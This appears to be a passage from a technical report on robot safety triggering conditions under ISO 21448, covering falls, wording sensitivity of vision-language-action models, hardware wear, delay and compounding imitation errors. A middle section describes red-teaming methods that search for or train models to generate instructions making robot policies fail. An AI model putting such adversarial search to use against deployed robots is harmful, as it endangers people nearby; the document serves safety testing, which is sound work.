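Speed affects both the chance of a fall and its consequences. To stop from speed *v* within distance *d* on a level floor, a robot needs a coefficient of friction of at least *v*²/(2*gd*). Stopping within half a metre takes about 0.10 from 1 m/s and 0.41 from 2 m/s, so a floor with a coefficient of 0.25 has enough grip for this stop at the lower speed but not at the higher one. Even a robot that can stay balanced while it slows down needs this grip. A robot is most likely to brake hard when someone steps in front of it, so it tends to slip when a person is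 close.

Extra weight does not by itself make a robot slip on level ground, because it raises the available grip and the force needed in the same proportion. A load matters more if it moves. The *RPL* humanoid's only failure with a payload happened because the load swung on its hook and shifted the robot's centre of mass. An entry for load should therefore include both its weight and how firmly the robot holds it.

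In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified six causes of falls from experiments on humanoid hardware: slips, trips, pushes, delays, sensor noise, and differences between the robot and its training model. They found that these rarely occur alone. For example, a foot may slip while the controller is reacting late. If an accident report lists only the wet floor as the cause, it may omit the condition that engineers could most easily fix.

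The system predicts when a fall is unavoidable and switches to a policy that makes the robot fall more gently. On a Unitree G1, it reduced peak contact forces by 68.3%. But the training weights protection of the robot's head and hands by their replacement cost and doesn't account for people nearby. A gentler fall is probably better for a bystander too, unless the robot rolls towards them.

Getting up after a fall can also be dangerous. *Humanoid Mobility via Attention-based Contacts* (2026) shows a humanoid that fell after a bad landing and after a perception error, and stood up by itself both times. When an attempt to stand on uneven ground failed, it kept trying until it succeeded. A moving leg could hit a person who bends down to help such a robot. Robots can also fall a second time, which *UniReLo* (2026) counts as a failed recovery. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026)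 adds that a robot may get back on its feet only after unsafe contact with its upper body, so a high recovery rate does not show that its falls were safe.

There is little evidence about people near falling robots. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) collects 126 events involving people and humanoids and codes each for how close the two were and whether anything hazardous followed. Half of the events come from online videos and the rest from publications and company demonstrations, so they illustrate what can happen but not how often. For now, engineers have to combine the chance of a fall with their own count of how often people come within reach. That requires a more specific triggering condition than "wet floor", such as "friction below 0.41 while stopping from 2 m/s within half a metre, with a person in reach of the fall", which gives a test team numbers to check.

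## Is the wording of a task a triggering condition?

A particular wording can be a triggering condition if it makes a vision-language-action model behave hazardously. But wording has no unit such as newtons or degrees, so engineers cannot give it a threshold. They also have to separate problems with the words from problems with the scene. The constructed examples below all start from the kitchen command "switch on the stove".

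| Case | Command and scene | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased, same meaning | "Switch on the hot plate" | Robot turns the oven knob instead |
| Ambiguous | "Switch on the stove", which has four rings | Robot heats the ring where someone is wiping |
| Contradicts the scene | "Switch on the stove", which is already on | Robot turns the knob anyway and raises the heat |
| Clear but unsafe | "Switch on the stove", with a tea towel on the ring | Towel catches fire |

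Only the rephrased command changes the wording. In the other rows, the command stays the same and the state of the kitchen makes it dangerous, so an entry in a list of triggering conditions has to include both the command and the state of the surroundings.

### Two studies of rephrasing

Two studies from October 2025 reached apparently opposite conclusions about rephrased commands. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and called them "largely insensitive" to changes in language. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) described the models it compared as highly sensitive to synonyms, word order and extra words. Both studies used the simulated tabletop tasks of the LIBERO benchmark and tested π0 and OpenVLA.

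Fei and colleagues had a language model rewrite each instruction by adding irrelevant context, replacing names with descriptions, or changing how much reasoning the command required. Guo and colleagues used synonyms, new sentence structures, and prompts with typing errors and distracting remarks. With the original wording, π0 succeeded in 94.2% of attempts and OpenVLA in 76.5% in the first study, and π0 succeeded in 96.0% in the second. The table gives the success rates after rewording.

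| Rewording | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites in *LIBERO-Plus* | 61.0% | 26.8% |
| Synonyms in *RobustVLA* | 78.7% | 57.7% |
| New sentence structure in *RobustVLA* | 84.7% | 59.1% |
| Errors and distractions in *RobustVLA* | 79.2% | 49.3% |

π0 lost more points in the study that describes models as insensitive to wording (33) than in the one that describes them as sensitive (11 to 17).

Differences in the rewording probably explain most of the gap in the numbers. One of Guo and colleagues' synonym commands begins "Retrieve the ebony bowl", which is stilted but easy to follow. One of Fei and colleagues' rewrites tells the robot to "propel the flat surface used for holding food", which many people would have to read twice to understand as "push the plate".

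The conclusions differ because the studies made different comparisons. Fei and colleagues compared rewording with six other changes. Rewording lowered scores by an average of 25.3 points, the second smallest drop of the seven, while moving the camera lowered them by about 62. They also based their explanation mainly on OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA that lost only 15.6 points and that Guo and colleagues did not test.

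The measured effect of wording also depends on which tasks are tested. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, point out that in some LIBERO suites each starting scene belongs to only one task, so a model can solve the task from the image alone. In the Goal suite, ten tasks start from the same scene, so the model needs the instruction. Simple paraphrases reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success in this suite from 97.4% to 90.3%, and instructions found by a deliberate search reduced it to 63.9%. An average across suites can therefore hide a model's heavy dependence on wording in tasks where it needs the instruction.

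Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found a similar split within π0.5. Convoluted phrasing reduced its success rate from 97% to 47% on tasks included in its final training, but made no measurable difference on other tasks, where it succeeded only about half the time. On the familiar tasks, even a small change in wording could have a large effect. The robot switched on a simulated stove in every attempt when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of attempts when told to "switch on the hot plate". Few analysts would have predicted the result of another comparison, in which "fire up the stove" always worked and "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time.

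Narrow training data is a likely cause. According to Srikanth and colleagues, LIBERO gives each task a single instruction, however many demonstrations the task has. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues) audits several widely used robot datasets and also finds little variety in their language.

### Telling robustness from neglect

A policy that ignores its instruction will pass every rephrasing test. To rule this out, engineers can remove the instruction or swap it for another and see whether the robot's behaviour changes.

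When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success on the Object suite hardly changed, and it fell substantially only on long tasks with several steps. They then kept the scene but named a different target, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and success dropped almost to zero. In nearly all the runs they examined, the robot carried out the original task, for example by picking up the soup when told to pick up the butter. This makes it unlikely that the new task was simply too hard, because the robot would then have reached for the new target and missed.

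Rephrasing and swapping together distinguish four kinds of policy.

| | After a swap, robot attempts the new task | After a swap, robot does the old task |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased command works | Robust to wording | Neglects the instruction |
| Rephrased command fails | Understands only some phrasings | Needs familiar words but does not follow their meaning |

Zhan, Chen and colleagues describe something close to the last combination in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*. In what they call "modality collapse", the image overwhelms the instruction, and the policy overfits to particular phrasings while ignoring what the user wants.

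Later tests confirm that models often neglect the instruction. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) reports that with an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT lifted the object it had been trained to lift in 90% of episodes, and OpenWAM did so in 92%. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that without an instruction, the robot's grasp points still clustered around the training object.

Language does sometimes matter, though. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) finds that on the Goal suite, an altered instruction often makes the policy perform another task it was trained on, even if that task is not the one requested. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes the same shortcut, in which the policy uses the instruction to select a familiar motion or location and the camera only to adjust how the robot carries it out. A robot told to "put the pan beside the stove" might then perform the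 trained motion for putting it *on* the stove.

Acting on a familiar scene regardless of the instruction is a greater safety concern than a low success rate on paraphrases. A robot that fails to respond to "hot plate" may leave the stove cold, but one that has only practised switching the stove on might do so when told to switch it off. A speech recogniser can also miss a sentence and give the robot an empty instruction, and the safe response is then to stay still. If the robot performs the practised motion in either case, the familiar scene triggered it, and an engineer who recorded only the words would have the wrong triggering condition.

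### Searching for instructions that fail

Engineers can search for instructions that make a robot fail, much as they search for shapes and terrains that do. *Red Teaming Language-Conditioned Robot Models via Vision Language Models* introduced an early method, Embodied Red Teaming. A vision language model writes instructions, a simulator tests the robot on them, and the ones that cause failures become examples for the next round.

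Models trained to search for harmful wordings can find ones that cause many more failures. In *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, Tong, He and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write such instructions. Such models tend to repeat a few tricks, so the researchers designed theirs to produce varied instructions. In tests on π0 and OpenVLA, these instructions reduced average success from 93.33% to 5.85%. The results show how much wording can reduce success, but not how often people at home would use such wording.

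ISO excludes deliberate abuse, so an instruction found by a search is relevant to SOTIF only if an ordinary user might say it. Srikanth and colleagues tried to keep theirs realistic. They defined eight styles, including slang, rare vocabulary, vague adverbs and needless step-by-step detail, and kept the best-scoring instruction in each. If *p* is the robot's success rate with an instruction, the score is

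*J* = *p*(1 − *p*)

This value is highest when the robot succeeds half the time and zero when it always fails, which discourages gibberish. Forty people compared the new method's instructions with those from Embodied Red Teaming and plain paraphrasing, and on average ranked the new method's as the most human-like.

The researchers then tested four rewordings of "push the coke can" on a real arm, with ten attempts each.

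| Instruction | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 |
| Rewording 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Rewording 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Rewording 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rewording 4 | 10 | 10 |

Simulation predicted the ranking fairly well, perhaps because a sentence is the same in a simulator and a laboratory, unlike physical materials such as cardboard or mud. But ten attempts per wording are too few to estimate any one wording's failure rate precisely.

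Nearly all these experiments count only failed tasks, and a failure such as pushing a can incorrectly doesn't hurt anyone. *SABER* (2026) makes small, plausible edits to instructions and also looks for unsafe behaviour and broken constraints.

Retraining OpenVLA-OFT on the instructions found by Srikanth and colleagues' search raised its success rate from 63.9% to 88.9% on new instructions from the same search. Its success rate with the original wording fell slightly, from 97.4% to 93.8%. Retraining the same model on ordinary paraphrases reduced its success rate with the original wording to 62.2%.

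Guo and colleagues instead trained π0 to produce the same actions when only the wording changed. Success with synonyms rose from 78.7% to 91.3%, but success with errors and distractions rose by only one percentage point. In a scene with only one possible task, a policy could meet this training objective by ignoring the instruction, so developers should repeat the swap test after training.

How SOTIF classifies a rephrasing failure depends on which commands the developers said the robot would accept. If they specified that it accepts everyday speech, its failure with "hot plate" is a performance insufficiency. If they never stated which phrasings it must handle, the specification is insufficient. If the manual lists 20 permitted commands and a user tries another, that is arguably misuse, though highly foreseeable.

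### Translating the command first

Another approach leaves the policy unchanged and rewords the user's instructions into ones the policy can handle. Watts and Cui scored thousands of phrasings, either by the robot's success in simulation or, for tasks they could not simulate, by how closely its gripper commands matched expert demonstrations. A language model turned the scores into ten to twenty rules, such as never changing "plate" to "dish". A second model rewrites each instruction once before the robot moves. On 12 tasks not used to derive the rules, this rewriting improved π0's success by 16% to 27% in relative terms.

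Fixed rules for rewording instructions don't work for every task. Adding "purple" before "eggplant" raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. A rewriter can also change an instruction's meaning. Replacing "hot plate" with "stove" is correct in most kitchens but wrong in one that has both.

Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) restrict the policy's language input more tightly in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their model, w²VLA, accepts only a skill and an object. A general-purpose vision-language model plans the task by converting a free-form request into a sequence of these pairs. In their example, the user wants the table cleaned up, with "produce" on the blue plate and the contents of the mug in the bowl. The planner returns eight steps, starting with picking up the banana, and chooses the skill for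 lifting the mug by its handle.

The policy then processes the two parts separately. It compares the object's name with each patch of the camera image to make a heatmap of where the object probably is, while the skill's name determines the motion. Because the list of skills is fixed, software can reject any skill not on it before the robot moves.

This should handle most rephrasing, since "switch on the hot plate" and "fire up the stove" could become the same pair. Tsagkas and colleagues have not shown that it does, because their instructions were already simple skill–object commands and their experiments tested whether the robot could apply a skill to a new object. The planner could still map an unusual phrase to the wrong pair, in which case the weakness would remain, but in the planner. Engineers could check for this without a robot or a simulator by giving the planner a thousand phrasings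 of a command and comparing the pairs it returns.

### Ambiguous commands

Rephrasing a command can accidentally make it ambiguous. When Watts and Cui looked for single words that changed π0.5's success, they discarded eight of 23 significant results because a general noun such as "bottle" could refer to more than one object in the scene. The robot might have understood "bottle" and failed because it chose a different one.

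No policy can reliably resolve "switch on the stove" if the stove has four rings and nothing indicates which one the user means. The robot has to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gave robots a way to decide when to do so, using a statistical technique called conformal prediction. It works as follows:

1. A language model lists possible actions for a command and gives each a probability.
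2. Beforehand, the developers collect *N* example commands for which they know the right action. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the limit *q*.
4. For a new command, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

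Suppose the developers have 99 examples and accept an error rate of 10%. The limit is then the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2. For the stove, the model might give 0.5 to the front left ring, 0.35 to the front right and less than 0.2 to each of the others. Two actions remain, so the robot asks which front ring to use.

The remaining actions include the right one for at least 90% of new commands on average, provided that these resemble the examples. The model may still often misread the commands of a particular household. An error rate of 10% is far too high for a stove. With *N* examples, the method cannot guarantee an error rate below 1/(*N* + 1), so a guaranteed rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 examples. Even with enough examples, the method treats heating the wrong ring and fetching the wrong spoon as equal errors.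 Developers could set a lower error rate for commands that involve heat or blades, but the robot would then ask more questions.

Asking the user helps only if the policy follows the answer. A policy that ignores instructions may heat its usual ring even after the user says "front right". Developers should therefore include the user's answers in the swap test.

An ambiguous command isn't misuse, because people routinely leave out details. If the specification doesn't state what the robot should do when several actions fit the command, the specification is insufficient. If it requires the robot to ask for clarification and an overconfident planner doesn't ask, the planner's performance is insufficient.

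### Commands that do not fit the scene, or are unsafe in it

When a command contradicts the scene, the robot should do nothing, which many policies never learned to do. Every demonstration of switching on a stove presumably began with the stove off and ended with the robot turning the knob. w²VLA names the object separately, but that does not guarantee that the robot notices when the object is missing. The model scales its heatmap values to add up to 1, so the map always highlights something, even if the object is in another room. Tsagkas and colleagues expect that a wrong object name will make the robot fail to locate the object rather than silently behave incorrectly. That seems optimistic unless a separate check can reject a weak match.

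Clear but unsafe commands are the hardest to fix through language. "Switch on the stove" has only one sensible meaning when a single ring is free to use, so a robot that follows it perfectly will still set fire to a towel lying on that ring. When Zhang and colleagues added a risky object to a scene without changing the instruction, more capable models were usually less safe. Improving how well a policy follows instructions could therefore make this problem worse.

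Here the gap is usually in the specification, which doesn't require the robot to check the stove ring first. The user may contribute by giving the command from the next room without looking. That is reasonably foreseeable misuse if the manual tells users to check the stove, and developers have to plan for it. Deliberately telling the robot to burn the towel is outside the standard's scope.

A usable entry for this condition would be "command to heat a ring while anything other than cookware is on it". A test team could test it with the stove's power off, using a towel, a chopping board and a plastic bowl, and count how often the robot turns the knob. Repeating the test with ten phrasings of the command would show whether a check that works for "switch on the stove" also works for "fire up the stove".

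## Is the state of the robot's hardware a triggering condition or a fault?

Gripper pads wear smooth, cameras get knocked and motors heat up. On one view, these changes are faults that functional safety and maintenance should handle, so developers only have to test the policy on hardware in good condition. On the other view, the policy should tolerate ordinary wear because every working robot is somewhere between new and worn out, and any wear that makes the policy dangerous is a triggering condition.

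ISO 21448 partly supports the second view. ISO gives two examples of hardware that can matter for SOTIF even when it isn't broken. A sensor's position and mounting can matter because vibration may make its output noisy, and a windscreen's optical properties can affect the camera behind it.

Calling a worn pad a fault would not automatically bring it under ISO 26262 either, because that standard covers only electrical and electronic systems.

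### Three cases

The answer depends on whether a part is outside its specification, has drifted within its tolerance, or has changed in a way the manufacturer permits. The limits in these examples are made up for illustration.

| Case | Gripper pad | Camera | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside specification | Worn to 1 mm (limit 2 mm) | Turned by 10° (limit 3°) | Fault |
| Drift within tolerance | 3 mm thick but polished smooth | Turned by 2° | Potential triggering condition |
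| Permitted change | Approved pad of harder rubber | Approved bracket 6 cm closer to the fingers | Potential triggering condition |

Drift within tolerance is the hardest case to notice, because the part passes inspection. A full seven-kilogram paint tin, held with 60 newtons per finger, needs a coefficient of friction of 0.57. If a new pad provides 0.8 and one worn smooth provides 0.5, the tin falls from the worn pad even though the pad is still thick enough to meet the maintenance limit. The specification is insufficient because it sets a limit on thickness, while the grip depends on friction.

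### Cameras and grippers

Hwang, Seo and Won (2026), in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, changed the hardware around five vision-language-action models in simulation. The X-VLA model completed 116 of 120 attempts with the original hardware. It completed 101 when the external camera was turned by 2°, and ten when it was turned by 10°. These rotations shift the apparent position of an object one metre away by about 3.5 cm and 18 cm.

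A 3° limit would allow a noticeable loss in performance with this policy, even though it may look strict to a mechanic. The right limit might also differ between policies. Turning the wrist camera by 10° barely affected X-VLA, which still succeeded 113 times, but reduced π0.5 from 108 successes to 63. A software update could therefore turn a harmless camera angle into a triggering condition.

Changing the gripper had a larger effect. No model succeeded more than 30 times in 120 with any of three industrial grippers, although each gripper could lift the bowl in a scripted grasp. Hwang and colleagues tested appearance and mechanics separately for one of these grippers. The table gives the number of successes in 100 attempts.

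| Simulated gripper | X-VLA | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | τ0-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89 | 82 | 94 | 97 |
| New appearance, original mechanics | 0 | 2 | 72 | 49 |
| Original appearance, new mechanics | 43 | 35 | 29 | 9 |
| New appearance and mechanics | 0 | 1 | 16 | 13 |

X-VLA and π0.5 failed mainly because of the gripper's changed appearance in the wrist camera, and the other two mainly because of its changed mechanics. With the new mechanics, the gripper housing also touched a neighbouring dish in 17 of GR00T's attempts, compared with six with the original. Such unintended contact is closer to a hazard than a missed grasp is.

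Calibration alone can correct some configuration errors. When the researchers rotated the robot's base by 15°, π0.5's successes fell from 108 of 120 to 25. They then measured the rotation with six short test movements and corrected the commands to match, which raised successes to 110 without retraining. All these results come from simulation, so a real robot may fail at different angles.

### What "robot change" alters in IndustrialVLA-Bench

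*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) tested six released models in simulation. The models averaged between 96.5% and 98.1% on unchanged tasks, but only 58.26% under camera changes and 60.35% under robot changes. Lighting changes had little effect, with an average of 95.42%. These results may not be a general measure of sensitivity to hardware.

The 60.35% measures sensitivity to an unfamiliar starting posture and is not a proxy for wear. The tests come from *LIBERO-Plus*, where the only robot change Fei and colleagues specify is altering the arm's starting joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians (about 6° to 29°). The motors, gears and gripper stay the same. Wang and colleagues describe the robot changes as affecting "robot appearance or embodiment", which sounds like a different or worn arm.

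The camera figure is relevant to hardware, but it averages very different changes. Some tests turn the camera by 2° to 10°, as a knock might. Others move it to as much as twice its original distance, or 15° to 75° around the scene, which is more like installing it somewhere else. A maintenance team therefore cannot use the average to decide how far a camera may shift before it needs realigning.

Later results also suggest that the two weaknesses are separate. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 96.2% with changed starting postures but only 60.9% with changed cameras.

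### Backlash and worn joints

Backlash is play between gear teeth. When a joint reverses direction, the motor turns a little before the arm follows. If a shoulder joint has 0.5° of play on each side and the gripper is 60 cm away, the gripper can be about 5 mm from its calculated position.

*Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) simulated execution errors joint by joint. π0.5 succeeded in 97.0% of attempts on an unaltered arm. Backlash that grew during the attempt reduced this to 83.4%. When every joint had extra friction, backlash and flexibility to imitate an aging arm, success fell to 29.5%.

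Many earlier robustness tests instead added random noise to the robot's commands. In *PiHand* (Berndt, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a policy for simulated hands kept a higher success rate than the alternatives under action noise and under changes in friction and mass. That is useful evidence about small random errors, but backlash depends on which way the joint last moved, so the same error returns at every reversal. Training with random noise hardly helped against the simulated wear. It raised π0.5's average success across the seven hardware scenarios from 49.1% to 51.0%, but lowered the older π0's from 41.7% to 39.8%.

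Lee and colleagues also tested two real arms of the same model, one new and one a year old. The average mismatch between commanded and actual motion, on a normalised scale, was 32.9% for the new arm and 35.0% for the old one. The π0.5 policy succeeded in 43% of attempts on both arms. Updating the policy during use to correct the mismatch raised success to 76% on the new arm and 74% on the old.

The new arm's result supports the view that imperfect motion is an ordinary state of the hardware. But the comparison does not show that a year of wear is harmless, because the researchers trained a separate copy of the policy on demonstrations from each arm. The old arm's copy had therefore already learned from a worn arm. A better test would train a policy on a new arm, then repeat the same tasks with the same policy and arm a year later.

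Other experience with real robots is mixed. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT's developers saw success on two-armed tasks drop sharply within weeks and attributed this to wear in a few joints. *AutoEval* (2025) reports almost no ageing over two months in a pair of arms used to test policies around the clock. OpenVLA's results on three tasks changed by at most three successes in 50. Those arms had limits on joint effort and paused for 20 minutes every six hours to let the motors cool, which may explain much of the difference.

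Software can sometimes make up for wear. *Stand Up, NAO!* (2025) describes small humanoids that play football and get up after falls. Their success at getting up dropped sharply in 2024, partly because of a few problematic robots. It improved greatly in 2025 after a software update, even though the robots were the same and the problematic ones were in worse condition.

### Heat, low voltage and weak motors

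Heat is the clearest real-robot example of a triggering condition that is not a fault. Sagar and Senanayake had a small arm lift an object 20 times in each of three temperature conditions. It succeeded every time when its motors were below 45°C, 15 times when the shoulder motor was above 50°C, and 14 times when the wrist motor was hot as well. They heated the motors just by working the arm under load. A ten-minute acceptance test with a cool arm would not have revealed the problem.

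They also trained a small network to adjust the policy's commands using the temperature, current and voltage that the motors already report. The network raised success to 17 of 20 in both hot conditions. That gain of two or three successes could be chance, but the drop from 20 to 14 probably is not.

A motor's top speed falls roughly in proportion to its supply voltage. When a six-cell lithium battery drains from 25.2 to 21 volts, the motors lose about 17% of their top speed, and a walking robot's foot may land late. In simulation, low voltage reduced one model's success rate at lifting from 100% to 17%. Sagar and Senanayake chose the relation between voltage and motor response for their simulation and did not measure it on a particular robot, so the result shows that low voltage can matter but does not establish the voltage at which it starts to matter on a real robot.

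The effect of a weak motor depends on which joint it drives. In a simulation described in *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control* (2026), the mildest weakening of the shoulder cut the success rate from 97.5% to 45%, while severe weakening of another joint had no effect. A single limit such as "no motor below 80% of rated torque" would therefore be too loose for the shoulder and needlessly strict elsewhere.

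*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) compares two walking policies trained with randomly weakened motors. The one that also received each joint's condition as an input scored higher. With five weak joints, a simulated Go2 lost its balance under the ordinary policy but kept walking under the one that received joint conditions.

Tests on real robots can also imitate outright faults. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026) used software to lock one finger joint of a real hand for ten seconds while the hand turned an object. The researchers recorded joint positions and the object's rotation but not drops or contact forces, so the test provides little evidence of whether the fault was hazardous.

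### Delay

Suppose a robot's hand moves at 0.5 m/s and the policy's latest information is 100 ms old. The hand is then 0.5 m/s × 0.1 s = 5 cm from the position the policy is using, which is enough to push a hot mug into someone's fingers. If the robot's hand and the person's hand are moving towards each other, each at 0.5 m/s, the gap between them is 10 cm smaller than in the policy's data.

The triggering condition therefore depends on the product of speed and delay. If a handover can tolerate an error of 1 cm, a robot with a 100 ms delay must move no faster than 0.1 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, the delay must be no more than 20 ms.

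Computing the next action can use up that whole allowance. Wang and colleagues measured average computing times of 19 to 59 ms per call for their six models, or about 1 to 3 cm of movement at 0.5 m/s. Cameras, networks and motors add further delay. All of these delays can occur without a fault, but a network delay above its specified limit would be a fault.

Success rates from simulation usually do not include this effect, because the simulation is paused while the policy computes. A related setting is the number of actions the robot carries out before the policy receives a new observation. Hwang and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 391 of 400 attempts with a new observation after every 10 actions, and in 365 with one after every 50. But reducing X-VLA's interval from 30 actions to 5 lowered its success rate by about 25 percentage points. Developers who change this setting to make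 a robot react faster should therefore repeat their tests.

In experiments with humanoids, Meng and colleagues identified delay as one of six causes of falls. This is the most direct evidence for real robots, but they did not give a threshold in milliseconds.

### Who has to act

The classification determines who has to fix the problem. A mechanic has to tighten a loose camera mount, while developers may have to retrain the policy for an approved new gripper. If developers retrain whenever performance drops, they may be compensating for a machine that is wearing out.

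The same risk applies to a policy that corrects itself during use. It may keep succeeding while the gears wear out, until a gear fails under load. It also gradually departs from the policy the developers tested. One solution is to record the size of the corrections and call a mechanic when they exceed a limit.

Developers can divide the work in this way for each hardware condition. The examples are constructed.

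| Condition | What the robot can measure | Response within the limit | Response beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted camera | Position of a marker on its base | Recalibrate | Tighten or replace the mount |
| Backlash | Difference between motor and joint angles | Correct the commands | Replace the gears |
| Worn pads | Slip during a test grasp | Carry lighter loads | Replace the pads |
| Low battery | Voltage under load | Move more slowly | Stop work and recharge |
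| Hot motors | Temperature | Reduce the load | Rest, then check the cooling |
| Delay | Age of the latest image | Move more slowly | Stop safely and repair the connection |

Developers are responsible for how the robot responds to hardware states within the limit, and for showing that the response works. Beyond the limit, the operator or a mechanic has to act, and a monitor should keep the robot from continuing until they do. Some hardware states require this intervention. With a severely weakened shoulder or elbow, for example, the simulated arm failed every attempt at some tasks even when its policy received the joint's condition as an input.

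To check that a limit is safe, a team should test the policy on hardware at that limit rather than on a new robot. They could fit pads already worn to 2 mm, turn the camera by 3°, warm up the motors and run the battery down, first one at a time and then together. If the robot drops the paint tin only when all four are at their limits, each part has still passed its own inspection, so the triggering condition is the combination.

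## Can a state the robot brought about itself be a triggering condition?

A robot's own actions can lead to a failure in an ordinary scene. Suppose it reaches for a mug in good light, closes its gripper slightly too early and nudges the mug towards the edge of the table. It tries again from an awkward angle and nudges the mug further. No training demonstration included a mug so close to the edge, so the next attempts go worse, and eventually the mug falls.

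The triggering condition could be the state the robot reached, with the mug 4 cm from the edge and the gripper beside it. It could also be whatever caused the first miss, such as a reflection on the mug, in which case the state the robot reached is only a consequence.

ISO 21448's definition of a triggering condition is broad enough to include a state the robot brought about itself. The failure can be traced back to an earlier condition if, for example, a reflection caused the first miss. But if the miss was one of the small errors that every learned policy occasionally makes, there is no earlier condition to record.

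### How small errors add up

In plain imitation learning, a policy learns only from situations that the demonstrator reached. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of its errors can then grow with the square of the length of the task. Let ε be the chance of a wrong action per step in the demonstrator's situations, let the task have *T* steps, and let each bad step cost at most 1. The argument is short:

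1. The chance of at least one wrong action in *T* steps is at most *T*ε.
2. After a wrong action, the robot may be in a situation that no demonstration covers. Nothing limits its errors there, so it may pay the full cost in every remaining step, or at most *T* in total.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most *T*ε × *T* = *T*²ε.

Suppose a robot takes 500 steps, which lasts ten seconds at 50 commands a second. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. If the robot never recovers from its first error, it spends an average of 107 steps in an error state. Doubling the task to 1,000 steps raises this average to 368, more than three times as many. Real errors are not independent, since a policy that misjudges one camera image will probably misjudge the next, nearly identical one.

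Training on corrections can reduce the growth to order *T*ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, a method for collecting these corrections. The policy acts, an expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the developers add these examples to the data, retrain and repeat. Operators' takeovers provide similar data, but only once somebody notices a problem.

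The improved bound is *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To derive it, imagine the expert taking over one step later each time. Each extra step under the policy adds at most *u* times the chance of an error in that step, and there are *T* steps. The bound has two conditions:

- The error rate ε must hold in the situations that the policy itself reaches, which is a harder target than the demonstrator's situations.
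- The expert must be able to get back to normal within a few steps, so that *u* stays small.

If the robot in the example needs five steps to recover from each error, it spends an average of 2.5 steps recovering, and doubling the task's length only doubles that average. But if an error knocks the mug off the table, no expert can undo it. Then *u* may be close to *T*, and the bound is no better than before. Corrective data therefore protects least against irreversible errors, which include many of the hazardous ones.

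### Why continuous motions can be worse

This calculation counts every action as right or wrong. That works for chess moves but not for joint angles, which almost never match the demonstrator's exactly. By this count, a robot arm makes an error at nearly every step, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, instead measured how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrator's. They proved that for some tasks, the error during execution over T steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the error in learning, up to a ceiling. After 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130, so an error of 0.1 mm could become 13 mm if the constant were 1.

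This can happen even if the physical system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away on their own. The proof uses two systems with slightly different physics, each with its own demonstrator. The demonstrations do not show which system the robot is in, and corrections that steady one system make the other drift further. In a simulation of such a task, every learned policy that Simchowitz and colleagues tried had larger final errors than a controller that sent no commands.

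The result describes the worst case and does not predict how a particular arm will behave. It covers only policies that respond smoothly to the current state and whose randomness does not depend on that state. Many current policies fall outside this group because they use action chunking, predicting a series of actions of which the robot carries out several before the next observation.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that sufficiently long action chunks stop the error from growing with the length of the task if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. An arm that receives target positions roughly meets this condition, because a fast low-level controller pulls it towards each target. The robot has to carry out the whole chunk, because predicting a long chunk and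 using only its first action doesn't help. This may be why X-VLA succeeded less often when it received new observations more frequently.

Chunking greatly worsened the results for a simulated two-legged runner, which is unstable without constant correction. For unstable systems, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the commands the robot carries out during demonstrations, but recording the actions the demonstrator intended, so that the data includes corrections for small deviations. Mixed with noise-free demonstrations, this data limits the growth of the error to order *T*.

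The proof assumes that the physics and the policy are smooth. Contact breaks this assumption because the force jumps when a finger touches a mug. The theory therefore gives more reassurance about an arm moving through free space than about the last centimetre before a grasp. It also matters less for most walking policies, because they are trained by reinforcement learning and so train on the states their own errors lead to.

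### Describing a sequence of errors

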